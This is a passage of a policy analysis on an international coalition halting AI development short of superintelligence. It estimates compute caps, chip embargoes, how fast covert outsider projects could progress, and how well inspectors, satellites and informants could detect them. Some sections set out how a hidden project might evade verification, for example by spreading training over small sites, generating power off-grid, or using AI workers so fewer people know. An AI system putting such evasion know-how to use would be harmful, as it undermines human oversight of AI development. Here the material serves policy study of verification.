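Scher and colleagues judged that, with the methods of August 2025, models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations were not dangerous, but they wanted a margin in case methods improved. Models trained with 10^22 operations had so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist would be unlikely to reach that level by accident. The coalition could also test the models that members trained between the two limits to see whether methods were improving despite the research ban.

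A separate cap of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and had published the weights of many of them. The coalition could not recall those weights, but it could stop its own members from training them much further. An outsider could ignore the cap, so the route that takes a small state the least computing power might be to start from one of these published models.

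The coalition would have to lower the limit on clusters as methods improved. With a threefold improvement each year, keeping the same protection would require cutting the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually. They doubt that anyone could monitor such computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is another of their reasons for restricting research.

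The draft's numbers may already be out of date. If efficiency tripled each year, 10^24 operations in December 2026 would achieve as much as about 4 × 10^24 did in August 2025. If it rose sixfold each year, they would achieve as much as about 10^25. In either case, a lawful training run could now produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-R1 or better, which the cap was low enough to prevent in 2025.

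Scher and colleagues would prefer to cap what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan agrees that this loss helps forecast how strong a model will be at that stage. But it doesn't reflect gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its AI much more capable.

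### Making chips and running out of them

An outsider that can't find better methods needs more chips, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from one generation of its manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The specialised memory used with these chips also comes mainly from two or three companies. China has its own chip industry, which is one reason the draft needs China as a founder.

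Members would refuse by default to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Production would stop wherever inspectors could not track it. Even sales of chipmaking machines between members would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines than about chips because a chip typically lasts only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. They fear that a state might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

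The council could also limit how many chips members make each year to little more than they need to replace old ones. Otherwise the coalition's stock would keep growing, and any member that left would take more chips with it. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues considered a complete ban on making AI chips, which would be easier to enforce, but they rejected it so that permitted uses could still benefit from new chips.

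A coalition of middle powers might control part of this supply chain without either superpower, since the machine maker ASML is Dutch. The coalition could slow the growth of an American or Chinese stockpile but could not remove the chips already in it. Those chips are also not all in a few well-known places. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that the five AI developers with the most computing power had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs systems such as video recommendation, and a government could requisition it.

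If the embargo held, the outsider's chips would gradually wear out. If it lost a fifth of them each year, a stock of 500,000 would fall to about 164,000 in five years, but the remaining chips would be running better methods. A 25% yearly gain in efficiency would offset the loss, so at Byrnes's 30% the outsider would roughly hold its position. After five years, the remaining chips would do the work of about 80 times the original stock if efficiency tripled each year, and about 2,500 times if it rose sixfold each year.

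The loss might also be much smaller than a fifth. Companies retire many working chips because newer ones do the same job more cheaply. An outsider cut off from newer chips would have no reason to switch off its old ones, and MIRI's proposed ban on designing better chips would make existing chips obsolete more slowly everywhere. The embargo could keep a small state from ever acquiring a large stock, but it would delay a state that began with half a million chips only if the ban on research had also nearly stopped progress in methods.

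## How long an outsider would take to reach superintelligence

With the same stock of chips, an outsider could reach superintelligence in months or in decades, depending on how good its AI is when it starts. Forecasters use "takeoff speed" to mean how quickly AI covers the last stretch, from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence.

The halt level largely determines where an outsider starts. An outsider can use the AI that members sell, imitate it, steal its weights or recruit the people who built it, and a member that cheats already has the best AI the agreement allows. A higher halt level leaves less progress to make before superintelligence, and it gives anyone who obtains the permitted AI a better research assistant for making that progress.

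### Forecasts of takeoff speed

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a model of takeoff by Tom Davidson. It starts from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends with AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. Effective compute combines computing power with the quality of the methods, so a project can increase it by buying more chips or using them better. In the median simulation, going from the first AI to the second took three years. Superintelligence would come later, because the model ends with AI that can do what people do.

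*AI 2027* forecast that it would take about one year to get from AI that outperforms the best human programmers to superintelligence. For each milestone, it estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work at that stage. If people would need four years for a step and AI made research eight times as fast, the step would take six months.

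These forecasts are about leading companies in a race, whose chip stocks grow every year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending on chips 2.5, and better methods at least 3. An outsider under a tight embargo would gain only from better methods. At these rates, the industry would achieve Davidson's 10,000-fold increase in four years, while the outsider would need more than eight. The outsider would also start further back if it had fewer chips than the industry.

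### When AI research feeds on itself

The outsider could make up some of the difference if its AI did the research, because each improved AI would find better methods for building the next one.

Suppose AI does all the research in a data centre whose chips never change. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work needed for each gain.

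Economists measure this with the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At a return of exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and above 1 it accelerates. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Return to research | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
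|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 4.4 years |

At a return of 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the formula gives infinite efficiency in under five years. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems hit limits long before that, and that growth then slows, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the limits lie for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

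In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from past rates of improvement that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, so a return above 1 is plausible. The months it takes to train a new model and the cost of large experiments could slow the loop, but they thought AI researchers might find ways around both.

The computing power that experiments need matters most for an outsider with few chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power. In one version of its model the two are substitutes, so a company short of chips could make up for it with more researchers, human or artificial. In another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments,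 they are complements, so extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. It is unclear from the data which version is right.

According to a September 2026 proposal for a halt, existing models already significantly speed up the development of their successors, because researchers use them to fine-tune systems, improve training pipelines and explore new ideas faster than they could alone. Its author did not think that even OpenAI's GPT-6 could improve itself without people, but expected it to bring AI much closer to doing so.

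This kind of help is possible even with a return below 1, so it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. The leading companies' AI also works alongside large staffs with many chips, so an outsider that stole the same models would get some of the benefit, but probably not all of it.

### Plan A's covert project

The AI Futures Project modelled a hidden project in a branch of its scenario where China signs the deal and cheats. The hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the hidden project has about one chip for every 200 that would have been used for research if the race had continued.

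One reader interprets the branch to mean that the project would be expected to reach AI that outperforms top experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 or 15 years after the deal. The deal is planned to end in 2040, only a few years before those dates. *Introducing Plan A* gives the time to superintelligence as "somewhere north of a decade". To win, the project would have to stay hidden and move fast enough, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at under 10%.

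The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States does its part competently and that China starts preparing a year before the deal. Out of 200 million chips, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The central estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. The often-quoted 1.5%, or 3 million chips, is the total that governments would fail to trace, not one project's share.

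The figures are compatible, but 500,000 is only a third of the central estimate, so "more than a decade" is the result for a fairly small project.

A government could realistically fail to stop someone from gathering half a million chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of them. Those smugglers had to get past export officials, but they did not have to hide a working data centre from foreign inspectors in China.

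### Why one year's work might take ten

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 or 2031 without the deal. A reader asked why a project one year from superintelligence would then need more than ten years to reach it, especially when Plan A would make almost every new method public. China would also be unlikely to accept a halt that left it a year behind the United States, so its hidden project should start level with the leaders.

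The AI Futures Project replied that chips drive much of AI progress and the hidden project would have very few. The arithmetic supports this. A year of research in the race would use about 100 million chips. Half a million chips would take 200 years to do the same work if nobody improved the methods. By that measure, Plan A's estimate is surprisingly short.

Better methods explain the difference, because a project whose methods become three times as efficient gets as much done as it would with three times the chips. The table shows how long a hidden project would take to do the equivalent of that one year's work, with different numbers of chips and rates of improvement. The two slower rates come from an AI Futures Project scenario in which a hidden project with 100,000 chips makes its methods between 10 and 100 times as efficient over about ten years. The threefold and sixfold rates are estimates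 for the industry by Scher and colleagues and Ho and colleagues.

| Hidden chips (share of world total) | Tenfold in ten years | Hundredfold in ten years | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (0.1%) | 21 years | 12 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 500,000 (0.25%) | 17 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 1.5 million (0.75%) | 12 years | 8 years | 4 years | 3 years |
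| 3 million (1.5%) | 9 years | 6 years | 3 years | 2 years |

This calculation is much cruder than the one behind Plan A. Companies in a race would add chips and improve their methods during the year, which would make the real amount of work larger, but they would also repeat each other's experiments, which would make it smaller.

A project with 500,000 chips would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, as Plan A found, if the project's methods improve by less than about 1.6-fold a year. If they improve threefold a year, as the industry's have, it would need five years. The number of chips matters less than the rate of improvement. Having fifteen times as many chips cuts the time roughly in half, while going from the slowest rate of improvement to the fastest cuts it by about four-fifths.

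A hidden project would fall below the industry's rate of progress because its experiments would be small, its chips would age, and it could use only people it recruited in secret. In a discussion of MIRI's reply to the objection that states would cheat, one participant argued that few people know how to build leading AI and that most of them would face strong pressure not to join. A government that had planned its project for years could probably recruit some of them and gain their knowledge.

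### Methods that leak

How fast the project's methods improve also depends on what members discover and how much of it leaks. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects if members published nearly all their research, as Plan A proposes. It puts the share at about 47% if researchers and auditors worked behind a security barrier and released edited reports, and at about 14% if nobody could leave the secure site or send messages out.

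Suppose regulators halved the industry's progress in methods, from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold. A project with 500,000 chips that did no research of its own would then need about 12 years to reach superintelligence under full publication, 15 behind the barrier and 36 under complete isolation. Its own research would shorten all three times.

If regulators could not slow progress at all, the covert project would need only about seven years under full publication. The secrecy rules therefore matter less when members discover little worth stealing, so the AI Futures Project accepts leaks and proposes to limit what members discover. Under its plan, companies would improve their AI mainly by adding chips, which a covert project can't copy. Regulators would also push companies towards gains that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks or methods that work only at a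 large scale.

Critics of the plan in the AI Futures Project's discussion doubted that governments could do this. One imagined regulators in several countries arguing for months over a technique that companies had already copied, and thought such rules could slow progress at most twofold. Governments have a much better record of controlling physical objects, such as chips and factories. Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve slowly, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

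That alternative would also change the comparison in the table. A hidden project in a world with few chips would face weaker members, but it would still have to reach superintelligence with the chips it had hidden. In the AI Futures Project's scenario of a complete shutdown, negotiations on restarting AI are still deadlocked in 2040, and a project with 100,000 chips is by then a few years from automating AI research. Superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years, so even a tiny project might reach it in the 2040s if the halt lasted long enough.

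None of these estimates accounts for a wholly new approach that needs far less computing power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that covert projects would learn of such a discovery at once under Plan A's publication rules, and that nobody could then make it secret again.

### Starting late

The calculations so far use a steady rate of progress for the hidden project, which makes sense if people do most of the research. The AI Futures Project warns that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has taken over the coding. In the scenario, the deal starts a year before the "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading company. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote that things look "very good" at that point and would look even better if the deal came significantly earlier.

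The warning follows from the feedback loop. The project with 500,000 chips would need about ten years if its methods improved a hundredfold in that time. If its AI doubled the speed of research from the first day, it would need less than six. A fourfold speed-up would cut that to just over three years, and a tenfold one to about a year and a half. In the earlier example, where detection and response together take 21 months on average, the coalition would have only about an even chance of stopping a project with the tenfold speed-up.

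A halt that started late would also leave the project less work to do, but most of the danger comes from the AI it would have available for that work. If superintelligence were six months away instead of a year at the pace of the race, the project would still need more than eight years with no help from AI.

An outsider with few chips might not get a tenfold speed-up, however good its AI. If an AI researcher needed only as many operations as a human brain, about 10^15 a second, 500,000 H100s could run half a million AI researchers. That is a hundred times the 5,000 technical staff Scher and colleagues counted at the leading companies. But running that many would leave no chips for experiments. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which researchers can't replace computing power, most of the half-million would have no useful work.

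The balance would shift towards the outsider over time. On conservative assumptions, Genewein and colleagues estimate that running a given model becomes about three times as efficient each year. If the outsider had access to those gains, it could run the same number of AI researchers on a third of the chips after a year and a ninth after two, and use the rest for experiments.

Under Plan A, members raise their limit on AI capability to the level of the most gifted humans by the mid-2030s. A covert project that obtained those models would no longer need to build an AI researcher, so the estimate of more than a decade depends on keeping the weights secret for years after the deal. The AI Futures Project says that a leak of weights would greatly accelerate covert projects, though it would not necessarily be fatal to the plan.

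Plan A's deal begins in 2029, but the September 2026 proposal estimated that AI was only one or two years from improving itself without human help. If that is right, the deal would start after the cutoff set in Plan A.

### Setting the halt level by time

The September 2026 proposal would set the halt at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Most proposals instead limit chips, the size of training runs or what AI may do.

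It is based on the Iran nuclear deal, but the calculation is harder because better AI helps to build the next AI, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the other half. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system would therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A system that is harmless in itself could still be too close to a dangerous one.

This proposal's endpoint is also below superintelligence, at either AI that can improve itself without human help or AI that would let someone carry out a biological attack. An outsider would need longer to reach superintelligence, though perhaps not much longer if takeoff were fast.

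The target is two to three years because the estimate could be badly wrong. The proposal's author would rather aim for three years and get one, which would still give governments some time to react, than aim for one and get four months. This allows for an error of about threefold, which is roughly the range in the table for a project with 500,000 chips if its methods improve at a rate between a hundredfold in ten years and sixfold a year.

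Meeting the target could require members to give up AI models they already have. The author estimates that self-improving AI is one or two years away, so a halt at the September 2026 frontier would already miss the target. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of at least the strongest models of the time, including GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. It would also let the coalition lower the limit later. For example, if someone published a method that made AI 20% more efficient, members might have to replace their best permitted model with the previous one.

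An outsider could still start from the best publicly downloadable model if the frontier models' weights were deleted. The author put that model six to eight months behind the frontier, so the deletion would set outsiders back by less than a year.

The coalition could gain more by limiting chips. The author suggests that a halt at GPT-6 with a given cap on chips might leave outsiders about as far from dangerous AI as a halt at the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice that cap. But this works only against outsiders whose chips the coalition controls. By the table's figures, halving a hidden stock of chips would delay a project by up to three years if its methods improved slowly, but by about a year or less if they improved at the industry's rate.

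Whether one year is enough after an error depends on how fast the coalition can act. In the earlier example, the coalition has an 89% chance of stopping an outsider that needs three years and a 71% chance if the outsider needs two. If the outsider needed only one, the nine-month response would leave the coalition three months to find the project, and its chance would be about 22%. To still have three years after a threefold error, the coalition would have to aim for an estimated time of nine years.

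## How late the coalition would notice

The coalition would have to discover an outsider's project and then judge how close it is to superintelligence. If the outsider works openly, the only delay is in judging its progress. The two delays add up for a covert project, because the coalition can't judge the progress of a project it hasn't found.

How much the second delay matters depends on when members would act. If they would act against any project beyond the halt level, they would only need evidence that it exists. If they would wait until it came dangerously close to superintelligence, as they might with a nuclear-armed outsider, they would also need to know how advanced it was.

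*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that warnings of a violation should be reliable, so that a violation would very probably be detected, and early, so that they come before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. This timing standard is stricter than a safe halt requires, because an outsider could gain a meaningful advantage long before it reached superintelligence.

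### Chips, power and buildings

American export controls are a real-world test of how well governments can track chips. In its study of chip smuggling into China, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, though it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The figure is an informed guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

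Analysts were also slow to see the scale of chip smuggling. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, judged it still fairly small. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 160,000 H100 chips into China in 2024 and another 480,000 in 2025. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Officials had stopped shipments to the buyer long before they made the accusation public. The coalition might face a similar gap between suspecting a state and having evidence that would persuade all its members.

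Sales records can still reveal missing chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory and could make such comparisons routinely. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace, and they make up the 1.5% that Plan A's outline expects governments to miss.

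Chips also need electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 would draw about 650 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. In 2023 the world had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which would have given analysts a fairly short list to check. But computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, new chips could do the work of 500,000 H100s on about 62 megawatts. A state might also generate the power off the public grid.

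Satellite and infrared images can reveal large buildings and the heat they give off, and suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment keep records of their customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining these sources with inspections, because images alone would often miss a carefully hidden site.

Epoch AI's public catalogue of large AI data centres gives some idea of what analysts can find without spies. Its researchers use satellite images to estimate how much computing power each site has, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a possible range of 30% to 79%. The researchers give priority to the biggest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024, so much of the rest may be easy to find. But most of the companies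 in the catalogue were not trying to hide. Epoch AI expects to miss some sites below 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A site just under that size could hold about 77,000 H100s.

### Informants

Anyone who works on a covert project might expose it, and the MIRI draft would protect and reward researchers who did. Even if each person were very unlikely to talk, the risk would grow with the number of people who knew. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 63% for 1,000 people and about 10% for 100.

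AI could reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies, argues that a small team could direct thousands of AI workers, which would be much easier to monitor than human staff. Its author thinks a company could keep rapid progress towards superintelligence secret this way, but considers it somewhat unlikely because of the power, buildings and money needed.

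The coalition would also have to believe its informants. According to the essay, an employee who announced that AI was dramatically speeding up research might sound like one more person exaggerating. Commenters replied that logs or internal papers would be more convincing.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but will also flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so human sources will become more important. If that is right and covert projects also employ fewer people, intelligence agencies will depend more on informants but have fewer potential informants to recruit.

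The coalition could also track the people able to build leading AI. One member of MIRI's team guesses that progress in methods would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working. If a state recruited many of them, their departure from their former employers would be noticeable. This clue, too, would become less useful as AI took over more of the research.

### Research and scattered clusters

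Research on better methods is much harder to detect than a data centre. According to early findings that MIRI cites, researchers developed about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Limits on chips would therefore not prevent most such research.

Members could agree to more direct checks on each other. MIRI suggests placing auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research, much as the United States keeps two government inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Inspectors could also compare the code for any training run above 10^22 operations with a list of approved methods, so that a cheat could not test a new method at scale on monitored chips. MIRI has not yet precisely defined the research it wants to ban or settled on a way to verify the ban.

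Verifying what happens in declared data centres looks easier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could develop the means to do this within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to check sensitive information without revealing it. A country outside the halt would accept none of this, so the coalition would know much less about that country's research than about a member's.

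A covert project might also spread its training over many small sites. The MIRI draft always prohibited this, but its original registration rule was based on computing power and connection speed, so it missed small clusters with slow connections. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews published experiments on this kind of training and uses a simulator to estimate how well it would work at larger scales. Because of the results, MIRI changed the rule so that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s.

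In the simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model on the scale of today's leading ones. The project also needs five times as many sites, which brings the total to tens of thousands, and technicians would have to visit each one. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence that led them to the rest. MIRI concludes that the project would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

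These figures are extrapolations to scales that nobody has tried, and they would change as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a job that needs 30,000 small sites today would need only about 120 in five years. The registration rule also applies only to coalition members. To stop an outsider from doing the same, the coalition would have to prevent it from getting chips or find the sites through intelligence.

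### How long a project could stay hidden

If the coalition has a 30% chance each year of finding a given project, the project has a 70% chance of staying hidden for one year, 34% for three years and 3% for ten.

The coalition also needs time to act on its evidence. The table uses the nine-month response from the earlier example, so the coalition has to find the project at least nine months before it would reach superintelligence. The last column gives the yearly chance of detection needed for a 90% chance of finding the project in time.

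| Outsider's time | Chance the project stays hidden throughout | Chance the coalition finds it in time | Yearly chance of detection needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 9% | 99.99% |
| 3 years | 34% | 55% | 64% |
| 5 years | 17% | 78% | 42% |
| 10 years | 3% | 96% | 22% |

Inspectors and spies good enough to catch an outsider that needed ten years to reach superintelligence would therefore be inadequate against one that needed three. For a covert project with 500,000 chips, the speed at which its methods improved could make the difference between ten years and three, so the coalition would need better detection if progress were faster.

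The earlier example assumed an average detection lag of 12 months, which corresponds to about a 63% chance of detection each year. If that chance is 30%, the average lag is about 34 months, and the chance of stopping a three-year project falls from 89% to 55%.

The yearly chance of detection would also change over a project's life. Buying chips and constructing buildings are probably the easiest stages to notice, while a finished site with a small staff might keep running unnoticed. If the chance of detection were 60% in the first year and 10% in each later year, the project would have a 32% chance of staying hidden for three years, almost the same as before, but a 15% chance of staying hidden for ten years, about five times as high as before. A coalition that missed a project at the start could not assume it would find the project later.

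Detection could also improve during a long halt, making covert projects less of a risk. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040, better lie detectors and technology that lets inspectors check AI work without seeing its secrets would make the governments in its scenario very confident that no covert project exists. But these tools would help most where inspectors had access to staff and data centres, which a country outside the halt could refuse.

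### How close the project is

The coalition could know where an outsider's data centres are without knowing what happens inside them. As 404 Media reports, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much. A data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs AI systems doing research. Most of the construction would also come before the period of fastest progress, which *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests might last only a few months, too short for the public to notice and react.

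The size of training runs is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, notes that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it uses more computing power on each answer. He still thinks large runs are worth monitoring, because they require visible amounts of chips and power and can provide evidence before the model is finished. The discovery of a run would be "information, not a warning" if the coalition learned of it only after the outsider had trained and copied the model.

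Some people who discussed the MIRI draft with its authors worried that after years of a halt, members would have no idea what a covert project could achieve. To find out, the coalition could run its own closely supervised project with as many chips as it thinks a covert project might have. A member of MIRI's team was undecided about this. It could work like the tests in which companies hire people to attack their computer systems, but it would also mean doing the dangerous research that the halt is meant to prevent, even though there might be no covert project.

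Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that only occasionally sees a rival's progress towards a bomb. The two have no agreement against building one, so the rival is much like a country outside a halt. Bas and Coe assume that American intelligence would get definitive information about such a programme somewhere between once every two years and once every ten. An outsider that needed only a year for the last stretch to superintelligence could complete it between two such reports.

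In the model, the rival has to master two stages, and the watching state revises its estimate of the rival's progress as time passes without news. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance each year of mastering the first stage and then a 10% chance each year of mastering the second. After five years without news, the watching state should think there is a 77% chance that the rival has reached the second stage, and after ten years 94%. It may eventually attack based on that estimate alone, and then find that the rival was still at the first stage.

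If the second stage is the easier one, with a 50% yearly chance of success, the estimate never rises above 43%. A rival that had reached the second stage would probably have finished already, so its lack of a bomb suggests that it is still at the first. AI development might resemble this case if AI systems doing the research made the last stretch the fastest. The coalition could then reasonably go on believing, until shortly before the outsider reached superintelligence, that it was probably still far away.

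In Bas and Coe's model, a state that expects somewhat better intelligence about a rival may wait longer before it acts, and the rival sometimes finishes its weapon in the meantime. They conclude that efforts to improve monitoring can therefore encourage proliferation. The coalition would face a similar danger if its members took modest improvements in detection as a reason to postpone a decision.

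### False alarms

The coalition could notice a covert project sooner by acting on weaker evidence, but it would accuse more innocent states. Suppose one of 50 outside states has a covert project. If the coalition demands strong evidence, it has a 30% chance each year of detecting the project and a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each of the other 49 states. If it accepts weaker evidence, the chances rise to 60% and 5%.

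The weaker standard cuts the average lag from about 34 months to 13. It also raises wrongful accusations from about one every two years to between two and three a year. In the first year, the share of accusations that are correct falls from 38% to 20%. The coalition might tolerate that if an accusation led only to a request for an inspection, but it would need a much higher standard before it attacked anyone.

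The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how many states cheat. The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project would not be worth starting under Plan A, because its chance of success would be under 10%. A reader of its blog objected that China could gain from the deal even if its covert project never succeeded, because the deal would slow the United States. If many states reasoned this way, more of the alarms would be genuine.

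A country's denials would not help the coalition much. Political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state planning a large shift in the balance of power has good reason to keep its intentions secret or ambiguous. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a state with peaceful intentions will make the same denials, so uncertainty can lead to a preventive war against either. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, the US government treated a small chance that Iraq would acquire nuclear weapons as a certainty, and was mistaken. Governments that feared extinction would be under even more pressure to act on a small chance.

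An innocent state might also refuse inspections because it feared spying. Inspectors who check a training run could learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. Daley describes how this can make an agreement harder to reach. A state restricts access to protect its secrets, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more access. Better tools for analysing inspection data make cheating easier to detect, but they also reveal more secrets, so the state has more reason to restrict access.

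The standard of evidence is therefore partly a political choice. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. As Daley points out, these numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation.

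### Whether undetected cheating makes a halt pointless

Some sceptics argue that a halt is meaningless if members can't detect cheating. One contrasts AI with nuclear tests, which are now almost impossible to hide even underground. Algorithmic improvements leave no physical trace, and a large training run may look like ordinary data centre work unless inspectors can closely watch what the operators are doing.

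Supporters of a halt reply that the coalition doesn't have to detect every new idea, because a state still needs chips to turn ideas into superintelligence. If members control the supply, an outsider with few chips will be slow, and one that gathers many will be easier to see. *Introducing Plan A* makes the point about visibility for existing chips, most of which are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. The detection table shows that a slow project would probably be found too, since even a 30% chance of detection each year is enough to find most projects that need ten years.

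The nuclear record gives this reply some support. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures and caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. A violation nobody discovered would not appear in that record, however. An earlier system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons focused on sites that governments had declared, and it missed some major violations. A coalition that watched only registered clusters could repeat that mistake.

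Methods for detecting nuclear tests also took a long time to develop. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive test ban treaty. Daley thinks detection methods for AI are needed sooner and proposes that governments, companies and independent scientists start testing them before anyone negotiates a treaty.

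The argument that a project's need for chips would make it slow and visible fails if superintelligence needs few of them. Steven Byrnes expects that a single chip will eventually be enough. *Introducing Plan A* accepts this limit, arguing that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The sceptics would then be right even if the coalition were excellent at gathering intelligence. As long as superintelligence still requires hundreds of thousands of chips, their argument is strongest against a halt that tries to verify a ban on research without also controlling chips.

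## What the coalition could do in time

In January 1961, governments were arguing about how to catch cheats under a proposed ban on nuclear tests. That month the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*, and arms control specialists still repeat the question in its title. Iklé pointed out that a government may cheat even if others are sure to notice, as long as it expects to withstand their reaction.

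In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) considered four things a cheating country might fear: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and harsher measures. He expected little from most of them. He thought the public would soon forget a violation, and the injured government may not want to endanger its other policies over something that has already happened. Restorative measures are a weak deterrent because a cheat who fails is no worse off than if nobody had signed. A harsher response would deter more, but the injured country would have to accept a heavier defence burden and a more intense arms race.

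A halt coalition could respond to an outsider's project by stopping it, or by resuming its own development and trying to reach superintelligence first. Only stopping the project preserves the halt. Resuming is what Iklé called a restorative measure, since it brings back the race that would have happened without the agreement.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, found few cases in which an arms control violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Nearly ten years of effort had failed with both Iraq and North Korea, partly because most parties to a treaty were in no danger from a distant violator. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's weapons, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's. Superintelligence would threaten every member, which should make a coalition easier to hold together, but only if its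 governments believe in the danger.

### From evidence to a decision

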